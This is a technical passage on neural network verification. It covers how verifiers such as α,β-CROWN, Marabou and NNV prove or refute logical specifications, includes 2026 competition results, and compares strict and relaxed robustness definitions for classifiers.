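| y | Allowed? | G | V | Counterexample according to V? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | yes | 0.35 | 0 | no |
| −0.03 | yes | 0.08 | 0.12 | yes |
| 0.25 | no | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
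| 0.52 | yes | 0.07 | 0.13 | yes |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.35 | 0 | no |
| 1 | yes | 0.55 | 0.1 | no |

V exceeds 0.1 for every forbidden output, but also for some allowed ones within 0.05 of the gap. The rules ensure that a true formula gives the right signal, but a false one can give it too, so the soundness theorem works in one direction only. If the verifier proves that the extended network never gives the signal, the original requirement holds, but it may also hold when the verifier finds an input that gives the signal.

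This can happen on the region [0, 0.5], where N's outputs run from −0.5 to 0 and the requirement holds. Even a complete verifier could return the input 0.47, for which N outputs −0.03, as a counterexample. The extended network in effect tests a slightly stronger specification than the user wrote.

Afzal and colleagues prove a limit on this error. If the formula is an "or" of "and"s or an "and" of "or"s, a reported counterexample misses each condition it should satisfy by at most 2η. They used η = 10⁻⁴, which would narrow the false zones in the example to 0.00005, and they saw no false counterexamples in their experiments. A much smaller η could fall below the solver's numerical precision. A user can check any reported counterexample by running the original network on it. When a user compares a strict and a relaxed specification, the two should differ by much more than 2η.

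Minimum and maximum layers avoid this error, but building them from ReLUs can take more layers than a sum, which handles any number of parts in one layer, because numbers have to be compared in pairs over several rounds. But the exact margin is more helpful to a search that follows the slope of the output towards a counterexample. In the example, V is 0 for every y below −0.15 and from 0.65 to 0.9, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow. Afzal and colleagues still count access to such searches as an advantage of their method, because verifiers can't always apply these searches directly to complicated formulas.

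### Comparing direct and layered encodings

Afzal and colleagues compared the encodings on 90 problems with MNIST handwritten digits, using three networks of about 500 to 1,500 ReLUs. Most of the formulas were about the classifier's confidence. The team first wrote each formula directly as constraints in Marabou, then gave Marabou the extended network with its simple output condition. Marabou timed out less often with the added layers than with the direct constraints. α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better still.

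Only the first result compares encodings alone, because the solver stayed the same. α,β-CROWN had no interface for entering the formulas directly, so its lead may come mainly from the solver. In practice, the layers let a faster tool handle such formulas. The team did not test minimum and maximum layers. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so the comparison covers only small ones.

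Complicated formulas remain hard even with the layers. The team checked a strict and a relaxed requirement on 305 problems with small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The strict one required the top label to stay the same, while the relaxed one required either the top label or the set of the top two labels to stay the same. A counterexample to the strict requirement can take nine forms, one for each other label. A counterexample to the relaxed requirement must also change the set of the top two labels, which can happen in 16 ways, so its query is an "and" of two long "or"s.

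| Requirement | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 220 | 44 | 41 |
| Relaxed | 157 | 28 | 120 |

The relaxed requirement holds wherever the strict one does, so it holds for at least 220 problems, yet the verifier proved it for only 157. Afzal and colleagues suggest that combining "and" and "or" made the search harder. A user can avoid some of these timeouts by checking the strict requirement first and running the relaxed query only where the strict one fails or is undecided.

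## How verifiers prove or refute each kind of specification

Verifiers fall roughly into two families. Bound-based tools, such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, compute a lower bound on the margin. Set-based tools, such as NNV, nnenum, CORA and PyRAT, compute a set that contains all the outputs and compare it with the allowed set. Both families easily handle output requirements joined by "and", but requirements joined by "or" take more care.

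A small version of the YOLO requirement shows the difference. An object's position x in a picture runs from 0 (left edge) to 1 (right edge). A network scores two boxes, and a box detects the object when its margin is at least 0. The right box has margin g₁ = x − 0.4, and the left box has margin g₂ = 0.6 − x.

- Strict specification: both boxes detect the object, so g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≥ 0.
- Relaxed specification: at least one box detects it, so g₁ ≥ 0 or g₂ ≥ 0.

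On [0, 1], the strict specification fails, for example at x = 0, where g₁ is −0.4. The relaxed specification holds because the larger of the two margins is always positive. Its minimum is at x = 0.5, where both margins are 0.1.

### Bounding the margin from below

A bound-based tool encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the number z entering a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is αz, and the tool may choose any slope α from 0 to 1 (Li, Song and Li, 2026, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*). The tool combines the lines from all the layers into one linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds the margin. It can easily minimise this function over a box by setting each input to the lower end of its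 range if the coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. If the minimum is positive, the specification holds.

Lines can give much tighter bounds than the separate intervals in the earlier examples. For the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], separate intervals only show that the output y is at most 2. The upper lines for the two units are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Both depend on the same input, so the x terms cancel and the lines add up to 1. This proves y ≤ 1.5, and even y ≤ 1, without splitting.

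A verifier can separately prove conditions joined by "and", such as the two bounds of an interval, and can use different lines and splits for each. In the example, the smallest value of g₁ is −0.4, so the strict specification fails regardless of the result for the left box.

### Searching for counterexamples

A negative lower bound may result from loose lines rather than a real violation, so tools also search directly for a violation. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual search, which follows the gradient. It starts at some input, takes a step in the direction that worsens the violation fastest, returns to the nearest point of the input region if the step left it, and repeats. For the strict specification, a search that lowers g₁ from x = 0.5 moves left and finds a counterexample once x drops below 0.4.

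The same search is misleading for the relaxed specification because it ends at x = 0, where the right box fails but the left box has a margin of 0.6, so the specification still holds. To violate an "or", the search has to lower the larger of the two margins. Starting from x = 0.9, this search moves left and stops at x = 0.5, where the larger margin is 0.1 and a step in either direction would raise it.

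A failed search doesn't prove that a specification holds, but simple searches find most counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs a gradient search and then computes bounds without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it gave 1,007 correct "violated" verdicts, compared with 1,182 for the best tool. For "holds" verdicts, the numbers were 544 and 1,982, so most proofs needed more than one round of bounds. Gradient search does poorly on SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples from it. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

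### Splitting on inputs or on ReLU states

When a tool has neither a proof nor a counterexample, it uses branch and bound. Halving the range of an input works well when there are few inputs, but the number of parts can double with each additional input. For image networks, tools usually split on ReLU states, and each split removes the error from the lines that bound one unit. PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLU states for larger networks. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of unit states, it records that combination and can skip other branches that contain it.

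The choice of unit affects how many splits a proof needs. Li and colleagues start from the input at which the linear lower bound is smallest. If the real network violates the specification there, the specification is refuted. If not, the input is a false counterexample, and it shows where the lines are too loose. In their illustration, one unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and both affect the output equally. At the false counterexample, the first unit receives 8, where its upper line is too high by 1, and the second receives 0, where its upper line is too high by 2. Splitting the second unit therefore removes twice as much error there, although a rule based on width would split the first.

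Each split usually raises the lower bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, followed the bound along every path of α,β-CROWN's search trees. On four of their five networks, more than 97% of the paths had no drop in the bound. On the fifth, 72.3% had none. The bound can fall because the tool chooses new slopes after a split and does not always find better ones. Ren and colleagues relied on this pattern to split on several units at once and skip the steps in between, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

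Relaxing a limit can reduce the computation such a proof needs. If y ≤ 1 becomes y ≤ 1.5, every lower bound in the search tree rises by 0.5, so with the same splits each path ends at the same point or earlier. Adding an "or" to the specification does not guarantee this, because the tool then has to bound a different quantity.

### Proving that at least one condition holds

Bounding g₁ and g₂ separately proves the relaxed specification only if one of the bounds is positive. Both bounds are −0.4, so the proof fails even though the specification holds. The right box is at its worst when x = 0 and the left box when x = 1, but separate bounds cannot show that these worst cases occur at different inputs.

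One split at x = 0.5 solves the problem:

| Part of the region | Smallest g₁ | Smallest g₂ | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | left box |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | right box |

The proof uses a different box in each part.

There is also a proof without a split. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, and the average of g₁ and g₂ is 0.1 for every x. A bound-based tool can find this proof by itself if the user adds the maximum layer described in the previous section, which computes

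max(g₁, g₂) = g₂ + ReLU(g₁ − g₂).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line of slope α gives αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, a weighted average of the two margins. With a slope of 0 or 1, this is the same as bounding one box alone, and the lower bound is −0.4. A slope of 0.5 raises it to 0.1. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to raise the bound.

When the margins are linear in the input, as they are here, some weighting always reaches the true minimum. In a real network the margins are nonlinear, and even the best weighting may leave a negative bound, in which case the tool still has to split.

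### Computing the set of outputs

A set-based tool passes the whole input region through the network one layer at a time. The exact version cuts a set in two when it reaches both sides of a unit's switching point. It leaves the active part unchanged and sets the unit's output to zero in the other. For the small network N on [0, 1], the cut is at x = 0.5, and the two pieces have outputs [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1]. The number of pieces can double with every unit, so the over-approximate version keeps one larger set instead of cutting. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments together, such as boxes and slanted boxes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which can represent any convex shape with flat sides. NNV tries a coarse over-approximation first, then a tighter one, and computes exact sets only where necessary.

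In the two-box example, the exact set of output pairs (g₁, g₂) is the line segment from (−0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.4). The strict specification requires both numbers to be at least 0. Each end of the segment has a negative number, so the network violates the specification.

The relaxed specification forbids only pairs in which both numbers are negative. It holds because a point on the segment would need x < 0.4 and x > 0.6 to be such a pair, which is impossible. The tool can prove this with one small linear program and no splitting. It couldn't prove it if it had stored only the range of each output. Those ranges allow the pair (−0.4, −0.4), where both boxes miss the object, even though the network never produces it.

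The segment does not fit inside either "g₁ ≥ 0" or "g₂ ≥ 0", so the tool has to test whether the segment contains any forbidden outputs.

A union of separate intervals causes another false alarm if the tool encloses all the outputs in one convex set. On the input pieces [0, 0.5] and [0.75, 1], N's outputs fill the allowed intervals [−0.5, 0] and [0.5, 1], as shown earlier, so the specification holds. But a convex set contains every point between any two of its members, so the smallest one around all the outputs is [−0.5, 1], which includes the gap between the allowed intervals. The tool has to keep the two output sets separate and compare each with the whole union. If it compared both with only [−0.5, 0], it would wrongly reject the second.

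If the input region is all of [0, 1], the alarm is real, because a continuous network with outputs on both sides of the gap must also have outputs inside it. On a smaller region, an over-approximation may overlap the gap even when the actual outputs do not. With exact sets, NNV can also compute every counterexample input, which a later section uses to measure failures.

### Using the specification to decide where to look closely

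Computing precise outputs for inputs that are nowhere near a violation wastes time. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proposed an early way to avoid this. Their algorithm computes an interval for each output over a box of inputs. If these intervals cannot reach the forbidden outputs, it discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half. It returns "safe" if no boxes remain and "uncertain" if a box becomes smaller than a chosen size without a proof, but it never returns "violated".

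They tested the algorithm on a random network with two inputs and two outputs. The requirement was y₁ < 1 or y₂ < 1, so outputs with both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≥ 1 were forbidden, and different boxes could satisfy different alternatives. They compared the algorithm with their earlier method, which cuts the input region into equal pieces. A second test used a network that predicts the position of a robotic arm from the angles of its two joints.

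| Network | Equal pieces | Guided by the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 111,556 intervals, 294.37 s | 4,095 intervals, 21.45 s |
| Robotic arm | 729 intervals | 15 intervals, 0.27 s |

Splitting the input region into equal pieces is a weak baseline, and both networks have only two inputs. With more inputs, bisecting boxes takes a lot of computation. Proving that a change to nine pixels could not alter one digit's label took 512 bisections.

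According to Ladner and colleagues, CORA now uses the specification more directly by repeatedly enclosing the set of unsafe inputs, in addition to splitting on inputs and units. For example, the output of the small network N never exceeds the line 1.5x − 0.5 on [0, 1]. A counterexample to y ≤ 0.8 therefore needs 1.5x − 0.5 > 0.8, or x > 0.867, so the tool can drop all other inputs. On the remaining piece, N equals 2x − 1, so a second round narrows the unsafe inputs to x > 0.9, which is exactly the violating set.

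A stricter specification leaves more of the input region to check after the first round. Under the stricter limit y ≤ 0.5, every input above 0.667 remains. Under y ≤ 1.1, a counterexample would need x > 1.067, which is outside the region, so the first round proves the specification.

Bound-based tools have adopted a similar idea. Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of a region where the bounds have ruled out counterexamples. Its developers report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

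### Output conditions that are not linear

So far every output condition has been linear, or a combination of linear ones. Qin and colleagues extended bound-based verification to conditions with squares and exponentials. One of their networks predicts the next state of a pendulum with friction. Such a pendulum cannot gain energy, so the specification requires the energy of the predicted state to be no higher than that of the current one. With height h, angular velocity ω, mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration g, the energy is

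E = mgh + ½ml²ω².

The verifier encloses the square the same way it encloses a ReLU. For a number a between p and q, a² is never above the line through the two end points, which is (p + q)a − pq. On [0, 2] this line is 2a, which gives 2 at a = 1, where the true square is 1. Splitting the range at 1 cuts the largest error from 1 to 0.25, and each further halving cuts it to a quarter again, so splitting works well for squares too. Similar inequalities bound the product of two different quantities.

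Exponentials appear when a condition concerns a classifier's probabilities. Softmax, the usual final step of a classifier, turns the scores yⱼ into probabilities by dividing each exp(yⱼ) by the sum of all of them. Suppose dⱼ says how serious it would be to choose label j, and the average seriousness must be at most ε. Multiplying both sides by the common denominator removes the division:

Σ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0.

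The verifier bounds each exponential in softmax from below by its curve and from above by the straight line joining the curve's end points. Kouvaros and colleagues left out the sigmoid in their landing network, but an engineer cannot simply do the same with softmax, because each probability depends on all the scores.

These bounds can be loose. When Qin and colleagues let each pendulum state vary by up to 0.02, they proved that the energy condition held in the region around each of 70.00% of the test states. A check on a very fine grid found no violation for 73.98%. A grid can miss violations, so the true share lies between these two figures. When they let the states vary by up to 0.06, the difference grew to 22.05 percentage points. For a network that helps add handwritten numbers, the condition involved products of probabilities, which they suspect loosened the bounds.

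The energy condition also revealed a difference between two pendulum models that predicted the next state about equally well. When each state was varied by 0.06, the team could prove the condition for 64.16% of states with one model but only 34.53% with the other. Over 200 steps, the model with the higher percentage followed the real motion much more closely.

### Where the tools stand

The annual competition published new results in 2026. Its regular track had 3,373 problems, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. The table lists the top six tools and nnenum. The last column also includes problems from benchmarks that a tool did not enter.

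| Rank | Tool | Holds | Violated | Wrong, or counterexample missing | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,382 |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,596 |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 1,937 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second. NeuralSAT would have finished third in 2026 without its penalties, 86 of which came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. Vibecheck is new. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It combines linear bounds and branch and bound with zonotopes and star sets, so it belongs to both families.

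The next table compares four tools on benchmarks with different output conditions. Each cell gives the number of "holds", "violated" and "undecided" verdicts, and a dash means the tool solved nothing or did not take part.

| Benchmark | Output condition | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | one bound | 20 / 12 / 0 | 20 / 12 / 0 | 20 / 12 / 0 | 8 / 12 / 12 |
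| cGAN | interval | 8 / 12 / 1 | 4 / 12 / 5 | 8 / 11 / 2 | 0 / 11 / 10 |
| YOLO | at least one box | 66 / 0 / 6 | 64 / 0 / 8 | 50 / 0 / 22 | – |
| ml4acopf | nonlinear, built into the network | 62 / 6 / 1 | 45 / 3 / 21 | 34 / 6 / 29 | 16 / 3 / 50 |
| Adaptive cruise control | nonlinear | 34 / 16 / 0 | – | 32 / 17 / 1 | 18 / 1 / 31 |

The tools differ least on the single bound and most on the nonlinear power-grid conditions. The output condition only partly explains this, because the networks also differ. The cGAN networks, for example, have up to 68 million parameters but a simple interval as their condition. Isolating the effect of the condition would require testing several conditions on the same network.

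In the cruise control row, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 problems and found 16 violated, while PyRAT found 17 violated, so the tools disagreed on at least one problem. Neither lost points, probably because of the competition's tolerance rule for near misses.

A wrong "holds" can also go unnoticed. On a benchmark of 200 problems with small vision transformers, the tool ACT answered "holds" every time, while no other tool proved more than α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT received full marks because no tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

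## Strict and relaxed robustness for classifiers

Most verification work on classifiers, which select the label with the highest score, concerns local robustness, the requirement that a small change to one chosen input never changes the label. Let x* be the chosen input, c the network's label for it, and ε the largest permitted change. Standard local robustness then requires:

for every x with |x − x*| ≤ ε, label(x) = c.

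For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The requirement refers to the label the network assigns, so a network can be robust around an image it misclassifies.

Standard robustness treats all changes of label alike. A network violates it by confidently mistaking one road sign for another, or by scoring "jaguar" slightly above "leopard". Several variants therefore consider the network's confidence or which labels it confuses.

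### Variants based on confidence

Let conf(x, t) be the confidence of label t at input x, which is the label's softmax probability as a percentage. Afzal and colleagues define three variants, with thresholds τ, τ₁ and τ₂ that the user chooses.

| Variant | Requirement for every x in the input region |
|---|---|
| Relaxed | label(x) = c, or conf(x, label(x)) < τ |
| Strong | label(x) = c and conf(x, c) > τ₂, but only if conf(x*, c) ≥ τ₁ |
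| Smoothness | conf(x, c) differs from conf(x*, c) by less than τ |

In one example, a network labels a photograph "horse" with 85.64% confidence. Changing each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range can change the label to "deer", so standard robustness fails. But in the altered picture, the network's confidence is only 24.13% for "deer" and 20.42% for "horse". The verifier proved that no change within this limit gives a wrong label 80% confidence, so relaxed robustness holds for τ = 80.

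Another photograph passes the standard requirement but fails the strong one. The network labels it "ship" with 96.17% confidence. No permitted change alters the label, but one lowers the confidence to 22.21%, which is too low for the strong requirement if τ₂ is 30.

If the confidence at x* is at least τ₁, strong robustness implies standard robustness, which implies relaxed robustness. Raising τ₂ strengthens the strong form, and raising τ weakens the relaxed form. If the confidence at x* is below τ₁, the strong form holds trivially, even if standard robustness fails.

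The strong variant builds on *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021), which compares the definitions of robustness behind different training methods. Its strong form requires only that the correct label's probability stay above a threshold. Casadio and colleagues warn that the threshold must be above 50%, because the correct label could have a probability of 40% while another has 45%. Afzal and colleagues also require the label to stay the same, so their version works with lower thresholds.

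Neither smoothness nor standard robustness implies the other, as an example from Casadio and colleagues shows. Suppose a network is 51% confident that a blurred digit is a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the label becomes 9, standard robustness fails, although the confidence has changed by only 2 points. If the confidence instead jumps to 91%, the label stays the same and standard robustness holds, but smoothness with τ = 10 fails. Smoothness does imply standard robustness when the network is confident enough at x*. For example, if the confidence at x* is 85% and can change by less than 10 points, the label keeps more than half of the probability, so no other label can win.

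Casadio and colleagues also measured how much the results differ between two such requirements. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and used Marabou to check 200 test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. One requirement was for the label to stay correct, and the other was for the scores to move by at most 10.

| Training aimed at | Label stays correct | Scores move by at most 10 |
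|---|---|---|
| accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| strong form | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| limited change in scores | 2.0% | 65.8% |
| limited change relative to distance | 34.0% | 100.0% |

In the last row, every image's scores stayed within the limit, but the label requirement held for only about a third of them. Training for the strong form barely helped with the label requirement, even though the strong form implies it.

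The training goal in the last row, Lipschitz robustness, limits the change in scores to a constant L times the change in the input. When used as a specification, it held for no image on any network. With L = 10 and input changes of up to 0.1, it allows the scores to move by at most 1. This is ten times stricter than the limit in the table, partly because of the chosen numbers.

### Variants based on the ranking of labels

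Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, argue that "not all adversarial examples are equally bad". Some mistakes are understandable, and a picture with two subjects may have no single right label. Their relaxed variants of local robustness use the set of the k highest-scoring labels, written Fₖ(x).

| Variant | Requirement for every x in the input region |
|---|---|
| Top-k | Fₖ(x) = Fₖ(x*) |
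| Relaxed top-K | Fₖ(x) = Fₖ(x*) for some k from 1 to K |
| Affinity | Fₖ(x) = Fₖ(x*) for some k, and one of the user's groups contains all these labels |

Top-1 robustness is the same as standard robustness, but top-2 robustness is neither weaker nor stronger than standard robustness. Suppose the three highest scores are 5, 2 and 1.9, and each can move by 0.5. The top label cannot change, but the third label can overtake the second, so standard robustness holds and top-2 robustness can fail. If the scores are 5, 4.8 and 1, the top two labels can swap places but the third cannot reach them, so standard robustness can fail and top-2 robustness holds.

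Relaxed top-K robustness is weaker than standard robustness because k = 1 is always allowed. Affinity robustness lies between the two if every label belongs to some group and K is at least the size of the largest group.

The affinity formula is stricter than a rule that allows any confusion within a group. Suppose "horse" and "deer" share a group that excludes "cat", and the top two labels at x* are "horse" and then "cat". A change from "horse" to "deer" then violates the requirement, because any set of top labels at x* that includes both "horse" and "deer" also includes "cat".

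In the formula, "for some k" allows k to vary from one x to another. Leino and Fredrikson describe and prove a stronger property, with a single k for the whole region. Afzal and colleagues verify the weaker formula. Suppose K = 2, and one change to the input swaps the first and second labels while another swaps the second and third. Both changes satisfy the formula, with k = 2 for the first and k = 1 for the second, but no single k works for both. The two meanings of "left or right" earlier differed in the same way. A system that needs to output one fixed set of labels needs the single-k version.

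To prove the property, Leino and Fredrikson bound how much each score difference can change within the region. For each k, they then find the smallest lead of any top-k label over any label outside the top k, and they take the largest of these values over all k. As in the earlier scheme, the minimum represents "and" and the maximum represents "or". If the result is negative, the network rejects the input.

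They tested this on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten labels, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels grouped into 20 larger classes.

| Dataset | Requirement | Rejected | Proved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | standard | 20.4% | 74.9% |
| EuroSAT | affinity: highways and rivers | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| EuroSAT | affinity: highways, rivers and crops | 15.1% | 81.9% |
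| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 7.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 64.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | affinity: the 20 larger classes | 59.9% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 56.2% | 36.0% |

EuroSAT gives each image only one label, although a highway often runs through a field. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those. The relaxed test is easier to pass, since an answer counts as correct if the true label is anywhere in the proved set. The team also trained a separate network for each requirement, so the table does not show how one network's verdict changes when the requirement is relaxed.

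### Replacing confidence with score differences

To avoid the exponentials in softmax, Afzal and colleagues replace confidence with the lead d, the difference between the highest score and the second-highest. With m labels, the top label's confidence lies between

100 / (1 + (m − 1)e⁻ᵈ) and 100 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

It is at the lower end if all the other labels tie for second place, and close to the upper end if all but one of them have negligible probability.

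For a threshold of 80%, setting the upper end to 80% gives d = ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the lead is smaller than this, the confidence must be below 80%, so the relaxed specification can safely allow the error. A counterexample in the linear version is an input at which a wrong label leads every other label by at least 1.39, which makes it at least four times as likely as the runner-up.

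With ten labels, however, a lead of 1.39 guarantees a confidence of only 100 / (1 + 9/4), or about 31%. If the top score is 1.4 and the other nine are all 0, the confidence is 31.1%. The real specification allows this error, but under the linear version it is still a counterexample. If eight of those nine scores are −10 instead, the lead is the same but the confidence is 80.2%, so the counterexample is real.

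The check can therefore report "violated" when the real specification holds. A "holds" verdict is reliable, but a reported counterexample may have a confidence as low as about 31%. The user can compute the counterexample's softmax, but if its confidence is below 80%, the real specification remains undecided. The conversion is exact with two labels, and the error grows as labels are added. With 43 labels, a counterexample's confidence can be as low as about 9%.

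Low thresholds have no effect in the linear version. At 50%, the required lead is ln 1 = 0, so the linear version is the same as standard robustness. The real specification would be weaker than standard robustness, because with ten labels a wrong label can win with a confidence of only 11%.

The strong form must guarantee high confidence, so its linear version uses the lower end of the confidence range. For τ₂ = 30 and ten labels, label c must lead by more than ln(9 × 30/70), or about 1.35. An input with a smaller lead can still have a real confidence of up to 79%, so this check can also report a violation when the strong form holds.

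The conversion can make the smoothness check useless for networks with low confidence. If the confidence at x* is 23% and the check allows a rise of less than 10 points, the confidence must stay below 33%. The linear condition for this requires the output for label c to be about 0.7 lower than the output for another label. But c is the top label at x*, so the unchanged image already counts as a counterexample.

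### How the verdicts changed

Afzal and colleagues ran 8,870 benchmarks on networks with about 500 to 13 million activation units. The four datasets supply only 458 pairs of network and input region, so the 8,870 apparently includes repeated tests under different variants and thresholds. They mostly used α,β-CROWN with the extra layers described earlier.

As the threshold for relaxed robustness rose from 60% to 95%, more problems held on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and fewer were violated or undecided. The paper shows this in bar charts but doesn't count the problems whose verdict changed. On MNIST, no problem was undecided at thresholds above 80%, probably because a weaker requirement leaves more room for loose bounds. The share of undecided problems stayed almost constant for the strong form, and for smoothness it rose slightly as larger changes were allowed.

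The paper does give counts for German road signs and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Threshold | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | standard, and every threshold up to 98% | 0 | 42 | 3 |
| ImageNet | standard | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| ImageNet | 60% and 80% | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 90% and 95% | 7 | 0 | 11 |

The one ImageNet problem whose result changed involves a picture of a carpenter's kit, which the network recognises with 94% confidence. After a tiny change to the picture, the network classifies it as an abacus with 38.23% confidence. A confidence threshold of 60% is enough to allow this error, but the verifier could rule out errors above the threshold only when the threshold was 90%.

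The road-sign networks make their mistakes with high confidence. One mistakes an 80 km/h sign for a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence after a change of 5/255 per pixel. The relaxed specification fails here too, which shows that the failures under the standard specification are not just close calls between two labels.

The MNIST networks have the opposite problem. Their confidence at every chosen image is below 57.5%, the value of τ₁ in the main tests, so strong robustness held trivially for all 90 problems. In two of the paper's examples, it is about 23%. A network that rarely reaches 80% confidence on normal digits can easily satisfy a relaxed specification with an 80% threshold.

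Smoothness failed on almost 99% of the MNIST problems, but this may be weak evidence about the networks. The team allowed changes of 5, 10, 25 and 40 points. If they used the same linear conversion here, the first three settings fail automatically at a confidence of 23%, for the reason given above.

The ranking variants, with K = 2, gave these verdicts on MNIST:

| Requirement | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
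|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63 | 18 | 9 |
| Affinity | 71 | 16 | 3 |
| Relaxed top-2 | 74 | 9 | 7 |

At least two problems must have changed from "violated" to "holds" under relaxed top-2, because only 72 were not violated under the standard form. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved affinity robustness for 162 problems, found 29 violated and left 114 undecided. The requirement holds for more problems than the verifier proved, as with relaxed top-2 on the same problems.

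Affinity verdicts also depend on how the user groups the labels. In one of the paper's examples, the label changes from 4 to 9. This change fails with the groups in the paper's illustration, which pair 4 with 8, but is acceptable with the groups in its experiments, which pair 4 with 9.

### Comparing two inputs anywhere

Local robustness applies only near chosen inputs. Almost no useful classifier can extend it to all inputs by giving every two nearby inputs the same label, because wherever the label changes, two inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close.

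Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this problem by requiring agreement only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. With conf(x) for the top label's confidence, the requirement is:

for all x and y with |x − y| ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, label(x) = label(y).

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts this definition to networks built from logic gates, which take binary inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) calls the definition asymmetric and adds a weaker, symmetric form that applies only if both confidences exceed τ. The asymmetric form amounts to standard robustness around every input with confidence above τ, and the symmetric form to relaxed robustness around the same inputs.

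Their example has one input x and two labels with scores x and 0. The label changes at x = 0, and the confidence reaches 75% at x = ±ln 3, about ±1.10. With τ = 75%, the asymmetric form therefore holds for ε up to 1.10 and the symmetric form for ε up to 2.20.

If the asymmetric form holds for ε in a box-shaped region, the symmetric form holds for at least 2ε, which explains the factor of two. When two confident inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both. The midpoint must therefore have the same label as each input, so the two inputs share a label.

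The 2024 study verifies such a property by joining two copies of the network and giving the combined network to Marabou. The networks had up to 50 units. One of them classifies loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Bisecting on τ showed that this network is robust above a confidence of about 75%.

The same method can check fairness if the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute. In a network trained on COMPAS data to predict whether defendants will reoffend, changing the ethnicity could change the label even at 96.9% confidence. The tool proved that this cannot happen above 99.9% but left the range between undecided. Part of the uncertainty comes from approximating softmax. According to the paper's formula, the approximation error is negligible for two labels, about 17 percentage points for three, and 50 for ten.

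TwoSafe, a 2026 tool, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs. It bounds the difference between the two runs directly at every layer, which gives tighter bounds than bounding each run separately and subtracting. The evaluation covers both forms of robustness in 20 settings on four networks.

| Form | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Symmetric | 15 | 1 | 4 |

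Under the weaker symmetric form, three undecided settings became "holds" and one became "violated". The counterexample for that last setting also violates the stronger asymmetric form, which the tool had run out of memory trying to check. No setting went from "violated" to "holds", so the results don't show that these networks violate the asymmetric form while satisfying the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetric form may just be harder to prove. The symmetric form was not always faster to check. On a network that recognises human activities from sensor readings, it took 6 to 12 seconds on problems that took under 3 with the asymmetric form.

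### Should a specification allow low-confidence errors?

The case for allowing label changes at low confidence assumes that the system doesn't act on low-confidence answers. Athavale and colleagues describe a picture that the network labels "dog" with 95% confidence, and a slightly altered version that it labels "cat" with 60%. If the system rejects every answer below 80%, or passes it to a person, the "cat" label would do harm only if its confidence were 80% or higher. Casadio and colleagues add that a small change to an ambiguous image sometimes ought to change the label, so a specification that forbids this may require the wrong behavior.

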